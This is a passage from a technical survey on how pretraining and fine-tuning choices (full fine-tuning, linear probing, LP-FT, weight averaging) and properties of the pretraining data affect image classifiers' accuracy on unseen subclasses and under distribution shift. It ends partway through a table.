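Two of the three models are ResNet-50s, so they are comparable with the 2020 network. One learned from ImageNet images without labels, using a contrastive method called MoCo-v2, and the other is the image encoder of a CLIP model. The third is a CLIP encoder with the larger ViT-B/16 architecture.

For full fine-tuning, Kumar and colleagues added a final layer, or head, with random weights and trained it together with all the pretrained weights. They compared this with linear probing and with LP-FT, which fine-tunes all the weights starting from the head found by linear probing. In the main experiments, they chose the training settings by accuracy on seen subclasses.

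The gaps in the table are calculated by subtraction, and the last column is the probit of seen accuracy minus the probit of unseen accuracy. The rows for training from scratch repeat the results of Santurkar and colleagues.

| Task | Model | Adaptation | Seen | Unseen | Subclass gap | Probit drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | none, trained from scratch | 92.4% | 58.2% | 34.2 | 1.23 |
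| Living-17 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | full fine-tuning | 97.1% | 77.8% | 19.3 | 1.13 |
| Living-17 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | linear probing | 96.5% | 82.2% | 14.3 | 0.89 |
| Living-17 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | LP-FT | 97.8% | 82.6% | 15.2 | 1.08 |
| Living-17 | CLIP ResNet-50 | full fine-tuning | 94.7% | 67.3% | 27.4 | 1.17 |
| Living-17 | CLIP ResNet-50 | linear probing | 94.7% | 78.6% | 16.1 | 0.82 |
| Living-17 | CLIP ResNet-50 | LP-FT | 95.6% | 77.0% | 18.6 | 0.97 |
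| Living-17 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | full fine-tuning | 97.8% | 81.5% | 16.3 | 1.12 |
| Living-17 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | linear probing | 97.5% | 87.6% | 9.9 | 0.80 |
| Living-17 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | LP-FT | 98.0% | 86.1% | 11.9 | 0.97 |
| Entity-30 | ResNet-50 | none, trained from scratch | 89.3% | 51.2% | 38.1 | 1.21 |
| Entity-30 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | full fine-tuning | 93.6% | 60.7% | 32.9 | 1.25 |
| Entity-30 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | linear probing | 90.6% | 63.2% | 27.4 | 0.98 |
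| Entity-30 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | LP-FT | 93.7% | 62.3% | 31.4 | 1.22 |

On Living-17, pretraining reduced the gap from 34 points to between 10 and 27, depending on the model and the adaptation method. On Entity-30, the smallest gap was still 27 points. Santurkar and colleagues had reached 77.6% on Entity-30's target subclasses by retraining the last layer of a 2020 network with target labels. The best pretrained model scored 14 points lower without those labels. On Living-17, the same retraining had reached 86.0%, which the larger CLIP encoder slightly exceeded.

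In all of these results, the held-out subclasses were missing only from the task's labels. MoCo-v2 was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes pictures of every held-out subclass, and CLIP's training data very probably included them too. The table therefore can't show how well a pretrained model handles a kind of animal that was also missing from its pretraining data.

The two ResNet-50s also show that more pretraining data is not always better. CLIP was pretrained on 400 million pictures and MoCo-v2 on the roughly 1.3 million in ImageNet, yet the MoCo-v2 network was more accurate on unseen subclasses with every method, and by more than 10 points after full fine-tuning. The pretraining methods also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but pretraining on pictures from the same source as the test images probably helped MoCo-v2.

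The probit column roughly indicates whether the gaps shrank more than higher seen accuracy would predict. If the trend line for these tasks had a slope of 1, every ordinary model would have about the same probit drop. Full fine-tuning would then have left little effective robustness on Living-17 and none on Entity-30, while linear probing would have left a good deal. But the slope is an assumption, and a steeper line would make all the pretrained models look less robust. The comparison between adaptation methods is more reliable. Kumar and colleagues plotted all three models on Living-17, and linear probing and LP-FT lay above full fine-tuning for each one.

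### Other evidence from BREEDS

Sometimes an engineer also has unlabelled pictures of the new subclasses while adapting the model. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested methods that use such pictures on all four BREEDS tasks, including Entity-13. The paper's scores average over test sets with seen and unseen subclasses and over different class proportions, so we can use them to compare methods but not to measure the gap between seen and unseen subclasses.

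FixMatch, which trains a model on its own confident guesses about unlabelled pictures, had the highest average accuracy on the vision datasets. Compared with training on labelled source pictures alone, it raised accuracy on Living-17 from 69.3% to 72.9%, made almost no difference on Entity-13 and Entity-30, and lowered accuracy by about a point on Non-living-26. Only half of the test sets contain unseen subclasses, so the effect on those could be about twice as large. Strongly altering the labelled training pictures helped more, adding 3 to 9 points across the four tasks.

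Models can also get above the trend line without pretraining. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) trains diffusion models from scratch to model the pictures in each class, and assigns each new picture to the class under which it is most probable. On Living-17, and more clearly on Entity-30, these classifiers had higher unseen accuracy than the 2020 networks at the same seen accuracy. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), which studies how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on unseen subclasses, also trains its Living-17 models from scratch. Neither result updates the table for newer pretrained encoders.

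### How fine-tuning distorts features

It is odd that training more of the network should make it worse on unseen subclasses. Kumar and colleagues explain this with a linear model that has two layers,

$$f(x)=v^\top Bx.$$

The matrix $B$ turns a picture $x$ into $k$ features, and the head $v$ turns the features into a score. Let each row of $X$ be a training picture and let $Y$ hold the correct scores. The training loss is $\lVert XB^\top v-Y\rVert^2$, and its gradient with respect to the features is

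$$\nabla_B=2v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X.$$

If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training picture, then $Xu=0$, so $\nabla_B u=0$ and training never changes the features $Bu$. Full fine-tuning then goes wrong as follows:

1. The new head starts with random or zero weights, so its scores are wrong even if the pretrained features are good.
2. Gradient descent corrects the scores by changing the head and the features together. The features change only along directions that occur in pictures of the seen subclasses.
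3. The head settles on values that suit these altered features.
4. Pictures of an unseen subclass also contain other directions, whose features are still the original ones. The head now gives these features the wrong weight.

A made-up example with two numbers per picture shows the effect. The first, $x_1$, varies among pictures of the seen subclasses, while the second, $x_2$, is zero in all of them and matters only for the unseen subclass. The correct "dog" score is $2x_1+2x_2$, and the pretrained model has a single feature, $x_1+x_2$. This feature is ideal because doubling it gives the correct score.

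Linear probing finds a head of 2, which gives the correct score for both seen and unseen pictures. Full fine-tuning starts with a head of 0 and changes the head $v$ and the feature's weight $b_1$ on $x_1$ until their product is 2. With very small steps, $b_1^2-v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at $v\approx1.25$ and $b_1\approx1.60$. A seen picture with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ then gets the correct score of 2. The weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so an unseen picture with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$ gets 1.25 instead of 2, an error that can't be detected from the training data.

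LP-FT avoids the problem here because probing has already found the right head. The training error is zero when fine-tuning begins, so the gradient is zero and the features don't change.

The general result is a lower limit on the error. At every moment $t$ during fine-tuning,

$$\sqrt{L_{ood}(t)}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

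Here $L_{ood}$ is the squared error on shifted data, $\sigma_{min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much those data vary in the direction where they vary least, and $w_\star$ is the ideal overall weights. The cosine measures how far the pretrained features $R_0$ extend into the directions $S^\perp$ that the training data lack. The two most important quantities are $\varphi$, the error of the initial head, and $\epsilon$, the error of the pretrained features. If the features are perfect, $\epsilon$ is zero and the right-hand side is positive whenever the initial head is wrong. In that case, linear probing has no error, provided the training data have some overlap with every feature.

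The limit applies throughout training, so stopping early can't bring the error to zero. The theorem guarantees errors in some of the missing directions, though perhaps not all. It covers only linear networks with a squared loss, and assumes that the training pictures leave many directions unused.

### When the explanation fits real networks

This argument depends on good pretrained features. Suppose the pretrained feature in the example had been $0.5x_1+x_2$. Linear probing would then need a head of 4 to fit the seen pictures, so it would give the unseen picture a score of 4 instead of the correct 2. Full fine-tuning would come closer, with a score of about 1.37.

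Something similar happened on Living-17 with an older network, trained with MoCo-v1, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10 points lower. Full fine-tuning reached 96% on seen subclasses and 71% on unseen ones, compared with 92% and 66% for linear probing. Freezing the features is therefore a good idea only if they are already good enough for the task.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had gone on too long. They chose each method's settings by accuracy on the shifted data, which an engineer could not normally do, and stopped fine-tuning at the best point. Fine-tuning the MoCo-v2 network then gave 78.6% accuracy on Living-17's unseen subclasses and 64.1% on Entity-30's, still below linear probing at 82.4% and 69.2%.

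A more direct test measured how far each picture's features moved during fine-tuning. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for seen subclasses and 0.0167 for unseen ones. The theory predicts that features of seen subclasses move farther, but the difference is small. In the linear model, features in the missing directions don't move at all. Real subclasses of an animal share many directions, so it isn't surprising that the features of unseen subclasses moved almost as far as those of seen ones. An average distance also can't show whether the features moved in a harmful direction. With LP-FT, the distances were only 0.0011 and 0.0009, which fits the idea that a bad initial head causes much of the movement.

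LP-FT was an existing trick that Kumar and colleagues applied to this problem, and the probing step adds little computation. Averaged over their ten shifts, most of which did not involve held-out subclasses, it was the most accurate method on both kinds of test:

| Adaptation | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
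| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On the held-out subclasses, however, LP-FT had no clear advantage over linear probing. With MoCo-v2, their accuracies were within the margin of error of each other. With CLIP, LP-FT recovered 86% of the accuracy that full fine-tuning lost relative to linear probing for the ResNet-50 and 75% for the ViT-B/16, but was still about 1.5 points behind linear probing. Overall, LP-FT had the best accuracy on seen subclasses and kept most of the accuracy on unseen subclasses that linear probing preserves.

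Other ways of protecting the features helped less. On Living-17 with MoCo-v2, training the head ten times as fast as the rest of the network raised unseen accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%, and penalising movement away from the pretrained weights raised it to 80.0%. Keeping the pretrained network fixed and training a second network beside it raised it to 81.0% but lowered seen accuracy.

There is also evidence that linear probing is not always better. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of adapting a model across six picture styles. Linear probing had the lowest accuracy on other styles, about 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, about 73%. Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite when they adapted a CLIP model to sketches and tested it on photographs, paintings and clip art. Linear probing reached 79.7% in that test, and full fine-tuning 55.5%. Differences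 in feature quality might explain the conflict, since the results with the MoCo networks showed that feature quality can change which method is more accurate.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that models pretrained on larger datasets had effective robustness during fine-tuning but lost it by the time training converged. A network with a random head starts at chance on every test, so its effective robustness has to rise before it can fall. Effective robustness was higher with larger and more diverse datasets and with harder examples. The robust models also correctly classified 10% of the test pictures that every other model in the comparison got wrong.

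Effective robustness can vanish even if the model forgets nothing, because it also shrinks when ID accuracy rises and OOD accuracy stays the same. In Kumar and colleagues' description of these results, ID accuracy kept increasing while OOD accuracy levelled off. On the illustrative trend line from earlier, which has a slope of 0.7, an ID accuracy of 85% predicts an OOD accuracy of 76.6%. If OOD accuracy is actually 85%, effective robustness is about 8 points. If ID accuracy then rises to 93% while OOD accuracy stays at 85%, the line predicts 84.9%, and effective robustness is close to zero.

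Fine-tuning does not always eliminate effective robustness. Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet, and the models kept significant effective robustness for almost all the pretraining datasets. They also looked for signs of the loss of robustness in the models' features. In most of the robust zero-shot models, a few components of the feature vector were far larger than the rest, and these large components disappeared after fine-tuning.

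To measure this, they used kurtosis, the average fourth power of the components after standardising them. It is 3 for a bell curve and much higher when a few components dominate. Kurtosis closely followed effective robustness as they gradually moved a model's weights from their zero-shot to their fine-tuned values. Engineers could therefore use a drop in kurtosis as a warning of lost robustness without needing shifted test data, but the result doesn't show that the large components cause the robustness.

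### Averaging the weights

The intermediate models in that experiment are useful in their own right. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* introduced a method called WiSE-FT, which fine-tunes a zero-shot model as usual and then averages its old and new weights:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Interpolating between the zero-shot weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ gives a model with weights $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1$, which is the zero-shot model at $\alpha=0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\alpha=1$. Fine-tuning started from $\theta_0$, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between the two sets of weights, whereas averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless model.

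WiSE-FT had higher accuracy under distribution shift than ordinary fine-tuning and kept high accuracy on data like that used for fine-tuning. The averaged model is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either original. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same averaging to language models to combine the variety of answers from early in fine-tuning with the accuracy gained later. Averaging is a plausible remedy for unseen subclasses, and Kumar and colleagues call it promising for their datasets, but the published gains under shift don't establish how much it would reduce a subclass gap. An engineer also has to choose $\alpha$, and accuracy on seen subclasses may be a poor guide to the best value.

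### Larger pretraining sets can lead to larger losses

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, tested whether models pretrained on the most data keep the most robustness. They used eight datasets that usually serve only to test ImageNet models on shifted data. These include ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, along with cartoons, drawings and artificially corrupted pictures.

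The procedure is to fine-tune a pretrained model on one of the eight and compare its accuracy on the other seven before and after. The average change for fine-tuning dataset $i$ is

$$RI_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)}-A_{pre}^{(j)}\right),$$

where $n=8$, $A_{pre}^{(j)}$ is the pretrained model's accuracy on dataset $j$, and $A_i^{(j)}$ is its accuracy after fine-tuning on dataset $i$. The experimenters repeated this for every dataset and averaged the eight results. In the main comparison, every model had also trained on ImageNet beforehand, so each one already had a working head for the classes.

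The table shows results for ViT-B/16 models. Average accuracy before fine-tuning is calculated from the scores on the eight datasets, and the other columns give the change in points. "AugReg" is a standard recipe of image augmentation and regularisation.

| Pretraining data | Average before | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AugReg | 42.7% | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 | +3.6 |
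| ImageNet-21K, 14 million pictures | 50.1% | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-21K, AugReg | 57.8% | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data, 400 million | 60.6% | −38.0 | −2.0 | −36.9 | −18.1 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion | 61.5% | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 | −21.6 |

The LAION-2B model started with the highest average and fell to about 23%, while the model pretrained only on ImageNet ended at 44%. But the size of the fall depended heavily on the training settings. With a different optimiser, AdamW, and a low learning rate, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. The models pretrained on the two web-scale datasets still came last for this architecture, so the ranking is better supported than the size of the losses.

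The supervised models in the study didn't collapse, so the cause of CLIP's collapse could be either the amount of data or the training method. To separate the two, Hwang and colleagues compared CLIP models that shared one architecture, ViT-B/32, and had skipped the ImageNet step. The loss grew with the size of the pretraining dataset, from 7.3 points with 100 million LAION pictures to 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with 2 billion. The models pretrained on more data had more accuracy to lose, but this doesn't explain the whole effect, since their final accuracy was also lower.

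The LAION-2B model lost more accuracy when it was fine-tuned on smaller subsets of ImageNet, both on ImageNet itself and on the shifted tests. Fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs in ImageNet's validation set had a similar effect to fine-tuning on the benchmark, lowering the model's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 41.5% to 12.6%, so the benchmark's unusual styles were not the cause. Overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, since the web-pretrained models learned the new data more slowly than the ImageNet-21K model and lost accuracy early in fine-tuning.

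Feature distortion doesn't readily explain the collapse either, and the cause is still unclear. The models in the main comparison already had a trained head, and LP-FT, which should prevent distortion caused by a bad head, barely helped. Hwang and colleagues found unusually large changes in the sixth block of the network, but freezing the layer that changed most increased the loss from 38.1 to 50.1 points.

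The experiment closest to fine-tuning on a narrow set of subclasses used Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 kinds of car. After fine-tuning on it, a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B fell from 66.6% to 6.8% accuracy on ImageNet, while one pretrained on 100 million images fell only from 52.5% to 43.9%. These drops are in accuracy on other classes, and a classifier that only has to label images as "car" might lose far less on unfamiliar cars. Fine-tuning can also make models lose earlier learning outside classification. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023), fine-tuning a medical scan reconstruction model, previously trained on diverse data, on one new dataset improved its results there but worsened them on all the other datasets.

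### A deployed classifier tuned on a few subclasses

An engineer can learn very little about which adaptation method to use from accuracy on seen subclasses. For the larger CLIP model on Living-17, full fine-tuning was 0.3 points more accurate than linear probing on seen subclasses but 6.1 points less accurate on unseen ones. An engineer who compared the two on an ordinary validation set, which contains only seen subclasses, would have chosen full fine-tuning, the worse method for new animals.

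The better method depends on how often unseen subclasses appear. With those figures, linear probing gives higher overall accuracy once unseen subclasses make up more than $0.3/(0.3+6.1)$, or about 5%, of the pictures. For the MoCo-v2 model on Entity-30, probing lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on seen subclasses and raised it by only 2.5 on unseen ones, so the threshold is about 55%. LP-FT beat full fine-tuning on both kinds of subclass in every comparison in the first table, so it is a sensible default for models like these. With a web-scale model and little labelled data, though, the results of Hwang and colleagues favour linear probing, or at least a very low learning rate.

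An engineer could estimate the effect in advance by leaving a few known subclasses out of the training data and using them for validation. This could matter a good deal on a task like Entity-30, where choosing settings by unseen accuracy raised the linear probe's score from 63.2% to 69.2%. (That experiment used the target subclasses themselves, so other held-out subclasses would probably give a smaller gain.)

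If a fine-tuned classifier does badly on something new, its features may still be usable. Mai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on only some of their classes and found that accuracy fell on the rest mostly because the scores for those classes were badly calibrated. Adjusting the scores afterwards recovered much of the lost accuracy. However, this remedy applies to whole classes missing from the fine-tuning data. A missing breed has no score of its own to adjust, because it shares the label "dog" with the breeds in that data.

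Even the best result on Living-17 leaves a substantial risk of error on unseen subclasses. CLIP with a linear probe misclassified 2.5% of pictures from seen subclasses and 12.4% from unseen ones, about five times the rate. CLIP's pretraining data very probably included these common animals, but a manufacturer can't count on it including anything similar to a newly designed part.

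## Which properties of the pretraining data matter

An engineer who wants a classifier to recognise dalmatians can change the pretraining data in several ways. Collecting more pictures of the same sort increases quantity. Spreading the same number of pictures over more breeds, backgrounds or styles increases diversity. Adding pictures of dalmatians increases coverage. A large web crawl usually increases all three at once, so researchers can't tell from CLIP's high scores under distribution shift which one matters. To find out, they have to vary one property and hold the others as constant as possible.

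### Captions, training method or data

CLIP's training images differ from ImageNet's, but CLIP also differs from earlier networks in using captions, a contrastive loss and written class names. The experiments in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* separate these possible causes.

Testing the effect of captions requires pictures that have both captions and labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo site Flickr, so the researchers traced 463,622 of its training pictures back to Flickr and recovered their titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained a CLIP model and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures. On most natural shifts, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.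 Replacing the captions with templates that contained only the class name raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5%, but also added no effective robustness.

The experimenters also tried the reverse, taking language away from a dataset that does produce robust CLIP models. They used SimCLR, which ignores captions, to pretrain a network on the pictures in YFCC-15M. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures with exactly one match, and fine-tuned the network on these as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions, and the two had similar effective robustness.

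Changing the wording of CLIP's class captions changed its accuracy a lot, but improved effective robustness no more than mixing the model's answers with random guesses would. Models trained on ImageNet pictures with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. These results left the training distribution as the main cause of CLIP's effective robustness. Captions still help indirectly, because they let researchers train on a varied collection of images that nobody has labelled.

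The experiments did not test data quantity directly, but relied on earlier evidence that models trained on random subsets of a dataset stay on the same line. They also measured robustness relative to the ImageNet line, so Shi and colleagues' objection to that baseline applies.

Captions may matter somewhat more than these results suggest. Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of picture styles. Both became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP was consistently more robust than the classifiers. They suggest that its richer captions could be the reason.

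### Sources differ, and mixtures fall in between

Web collections also differ from one another. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained separate CLIP models on 5 to 15 million captioned pictures from each of six sources: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo agency Shutterstock and two general web crawls. No source was best on every shift. Shutterstock did best on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. On ImageNet-V2, which is very similar to ImageNet, all six sources gave the same line relating accuracy on the two datasets.

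When Nguyen and colleagues trained on a mixture of 7.5 million pictures from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting line lay between the lines for the separate sources, so the mixture did not combine the strengths of both. Using all 30 million pictures gave nearly the same line as the 15 million mixture. As they changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. They describe this as diluting the robustness of the better source.

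Their theory extends the two-cloud model behind accuracy on the line. Each source, and each test set, has a direction $\theta$ that separates its two classes. With $n_A$ pictures from source $A$ and $n_B$ from source $B$, the classifier learns roughly the weighted average

$$\bar\theta=\frac{n_A\theta_A+n_B\theta_B}{n_A+n_B},$$

and the slope of its line on the probit scale is

$$\text{slope}=\frac{\rho_{OOD}\cos(\theta_{OOD},\bar\theta)}{\rho_{ID}\cos(\theta_{ID},\bar\theta)}.$$

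Each $\rho$ measures how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in that test set. The total number of pictures cancels out, so only the proportions matter.

As a made-up example, suppose both tests are equally noisy, with $\theta_{ID}=(1,0)$ and $\theta_{OOD}=(0.6,0.8)$. Source $A$ has the direction $(1,0)$, which matches the ID test, and source $B$ has the direction $(0.96,0.28)$, which is closer to the OOD test than $A$ is.

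| Training data | Slope | OOD accuracy at 90% ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.60 | 77.9% |
| Equal mixture | 0.71 | 82.0% |
| Source B | 0.83 | 85.7% |

In this model, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the slope for a mixture lies between the slopes for its sources. In practice, averaging the outputs of two CLIP models, each trained on one source, gave about the same line as training one model on both. Engineers can therefore estimate the effect of adding a source without retraining on the combined data.

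Mixing can still make sense for an engineer who does not know which shift to expect. A mixture of Shutterstock and Reddit pictures would probably be worse on sketches than Shutterstock alone, but better than Reddit alone. Engineers can also filter the data. Nguyen and colleagues prove, again for their simple model, that favouring examples that agree with a more robust model makes a new model more robust. LAION's creators did something similar when they used CLIP to discard pictures whose captions matched poorly. The theorem may explain why this worked, though real filtering is more complicated than their simple model.

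### Four, eight or twelve subclasses

Sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia differ in many ways at once. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) varies the number of subclasses directly, using the edited class hierarchy from BREEDS. The researchers chose 16 superclasses from ImageNet, each with 12 subclasses, and pretrained networks to predict the superclass. Some networks saw all 12 subclasses, while others saw only 8 or 4. The total number of pictures stayed the same, so a network might learn "dog" from 12 breeds, or from 4 breeds with three times as many pictures of each.

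They then fine-tuned every network on about 130,000 wildlife photos from automatic cameras, covering 182 species. They chose this task because ImageNet pretraining had been especially helpful for it in earlier experiments. The ID test used photos from the same cameras on other days, and the OOD test, as before, used photos from other cameras. Varying the architecture and the length of fine-tuning gave them enough models to draw a line for each pretraining set.

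The lines for 4, 8 and 12 subclasses were almost the same. The result was the same with 80,000 pictures from iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of living things, in seven broad groups such as birds, fungi and reptiles. The table also includes the other changes Ramanujan and colleagues tried.

| Change to the pretraining data | Effect on the line after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 4, 8 or 12 subclasses per superclass, same total | no visible effect |
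| More classes with fewer pictures each, same total | no visible effect |
| Only animals, or only objects, about 600,000 pictures each | about the same line for both |
| ImageNet's 1,000 labels merged into 232 | slightly lower |
| Labels merged further, into 5 | lower, but well above training from scratch |
| 25,000 pictures in total | lower, but well above training from scratch |
| 5,000 pictures in total | about the same as training from scratch |
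| Computer-generated fractals, same number as photos | much lower, but above training from scratch |

The number of pretraining pictures had the clearest effect, but even 25,000, about a fifth as many as the fine-tuning set contained, made the networks noticeably more robust. The content of the pictures mattered little. Pretraining on objects helped with wild animals about as much as pretraining on animals did, although networks pretrained on animals scored slightly higher overall. Stray animals in the object pictures are unlikely to explain the similar benefit, since only about 1% of a checked sample had both object and animal labels. Pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion worked as well as photographs when 150,000 were used and slightly worse when a million were used.

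For unseen subclasses, the main limitation is that the OOD test changed the cameras but kept the same species. A new camera brings a new background, angle and light. Pretraining on twelve dog breeds instead of four may not help a network handle these changes, but it may still help the network recognise a breed it has not seen. The experiment shows that subclass diversity in pretraining did not help with new camera locations, but it did not test whether that diversity helps with new subclasses.

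The range of diversity was also limited, since even the least varied version contained 64 kinds of thing. Ramanujan and colleagues note that diversity would matter in an extreme case, such as a dataset made by repeating one picture. The wildlife scores are noisy too, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

### Why more data seems to matter in one study and not in another

The results on data quantity seem to conflict. More training data does not raise the line in the experiments on CLIP's robustness, but it does in the wildlife experiments.

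The reason is that "more data" can mean different changes. When a model trains on a single distribution, extra pictures from that distribution make it more accurate on both tests and move it along its line. The wildlife classifiers learned from two distributions, and the number of wildlife photos was fixed, so a larger pretraining set changed the balance between wildlife photos and other pictures. This can raise the line, just as changing the proportions of a mixture can.

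The made-up example from Nguyen and colleagues' theory illustrates this. Let source $A$ be the 130,000 wildlife photos and source $B$ the pretraining pictures, with the same directions as before.

| Pretraining pictures | Share of all training pictures | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.61 |
| 25,000 | 16% | 0.64 |
| 150,000 | 54% | 0.72 |
| 1.28 million | 91% | 0.81 |
| 400 million | almost 100% | 0.83 |

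Five thousand pictures make almost no difference, and going from ImageNet's 1.28 million to CLIP's 400 million adds very little. This resembles what Ramanujan and colleagues found. After fine-tuning, CLIP models pretrained on 15 million or 400 million pictures lay on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet. (The analogy is loose, because pretraining followed by fine-tuning is not the same as training on a mixture, and the order could matter.)

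The example also suggests why pretraining did not raise the line for the satellite images. If both sources give the same slope, every mixture of them gives that slope too, whatever its size. An auxiliary dataset can raise the line only if it contains useful information about the shift that the task's own data lack.

For subclass gaps, this means doubling a set of poodle and terrier pictures should only move the classifier along its line, whereas adding as many from a general collection could raise the line, depending on what the collection contains.

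### Removing pictures that resemble the test

The most direct way to test the effect of coverage is to remove relevant pictures from the training data and train again. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* first used CLIP's image features to find the most similar training picture for each test picture. CLIP classified about 35% of sketches correctly when the nearest training picture was quite different (a similarity of 0.38), and up to 69% when the training data contained a near-copy.

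Common objects may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have near-copies on the web, so this correlation doesn't show that the similar pictures caused the higher accuracy. The experimenters therefore combined ImageNet with about 200 million web pictures and removed any web picture that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet picture was. By this measure, the remaining collection was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet alone.

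After 8.3 million close matches were removed from the pretraining data, the retrained model's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The ImageNet trend line predicts only about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Close matches therefore explain a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches, leaving about 30 points unexplained.

Removing the least similar pictures instead had almost no effect on accuracy until only 100 million were left, half of the web collection. Training on 100 million pictures chosen for six ImageNet tests at once gave roughly the same accuracy on those tests as training on the full collection. This is evidence that adding pictures does not by itself improve accuracy. But the experimenters chose which pictures to keep by comparing them with the tests, so the discarded half could still be useful for other tasks.

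### Removing a whole style

The drawings and paintings left in the pruned collection could account for much of the remaining 30 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues built a training set of only photographs, LAION-Natural, and a second set of only renditions, LAION-Rendition. They labelled 19,000 random web pictures by hand and used most of these to train classifiers that sorted the rest. Both sets exclude images that mixed photographs with drawings or were hard to place.

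On most tests of renditions, CLIP models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate as models trained on the same number of unfiltered pictures. Increasing the training set from 4 million to 57 million pictures improved accuracy but left this ratio about the same, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

Restoring renditions in place of 13 million of the 57 million photographs raised average accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests from 17.8% to 40.8%. Accuracy on photographs fell by less than a percentage point. The total number of pictures did not change, so the gain came from covering renditions.

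Training on more photographs still greatly reduced the number of renditions, such as drawings, that models needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. This suggests that pictures of other breeds could reduce the number of pictures a model needs of a breed that is rare in the pretraining data, although the experiment concerned styles and did not test this.

Removing renditions did not harm effective robustness on photographic shifts, including ObjectNet's odd angles and ImageNet-A's difficult pictures, which are closer to the subclass problem than drawings are. However, the filter did not remove any kinds of object from the photographs, so the result does not show how well the model would handle a kind it had never seen. The filter's settings also aimed for 98% precision, so around a million of the 57 million pictures might not have been pure photographs. Accuracy on renditions might have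 been even lower with a perfect filter.

### Pictures that CLIP saw but did not learn well

A model can see pictures similar to the test pictures during pretraining without learning to connect them with the right label. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) compared how well the similarity of the pretraining pictures and the learned connection to the label predict accuracy. They fine-tuned CLIP on pictures from several domains, such as photographs, clip art and camera locations, and tested it on a domain missing from the fine-tuning data.

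One predictor was the similarity between a test picture and its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data. The other was the alignment score, which measures how well CLIP matches the picture to the caption for its correct label before fine-tuning. In the earlier notation, with all vectors scaled to length one, it is

$$a(x,y)=\langle g(x),h(s_y)\rangle.$$

Similarity only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning, while the alignment score predicted it well. Accuracy was close to zero for some pictures with low scores and almost perfect for those with high scores. Teterwak and colleagues then split five standard datasets at a score of 0.21. They left out pictures with scores below 0.15, many of which were mislabeled, and those above 0.4, which often contained the class name as written text.

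The table shows average accuracy over the five datasets. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that averages the old and new weights and uses CLIP's text encoder to limit changes to the model's outputs. The model in the last row had also trained on labelled pictures from the test domain.

| Method | High alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0% | 48.1% |
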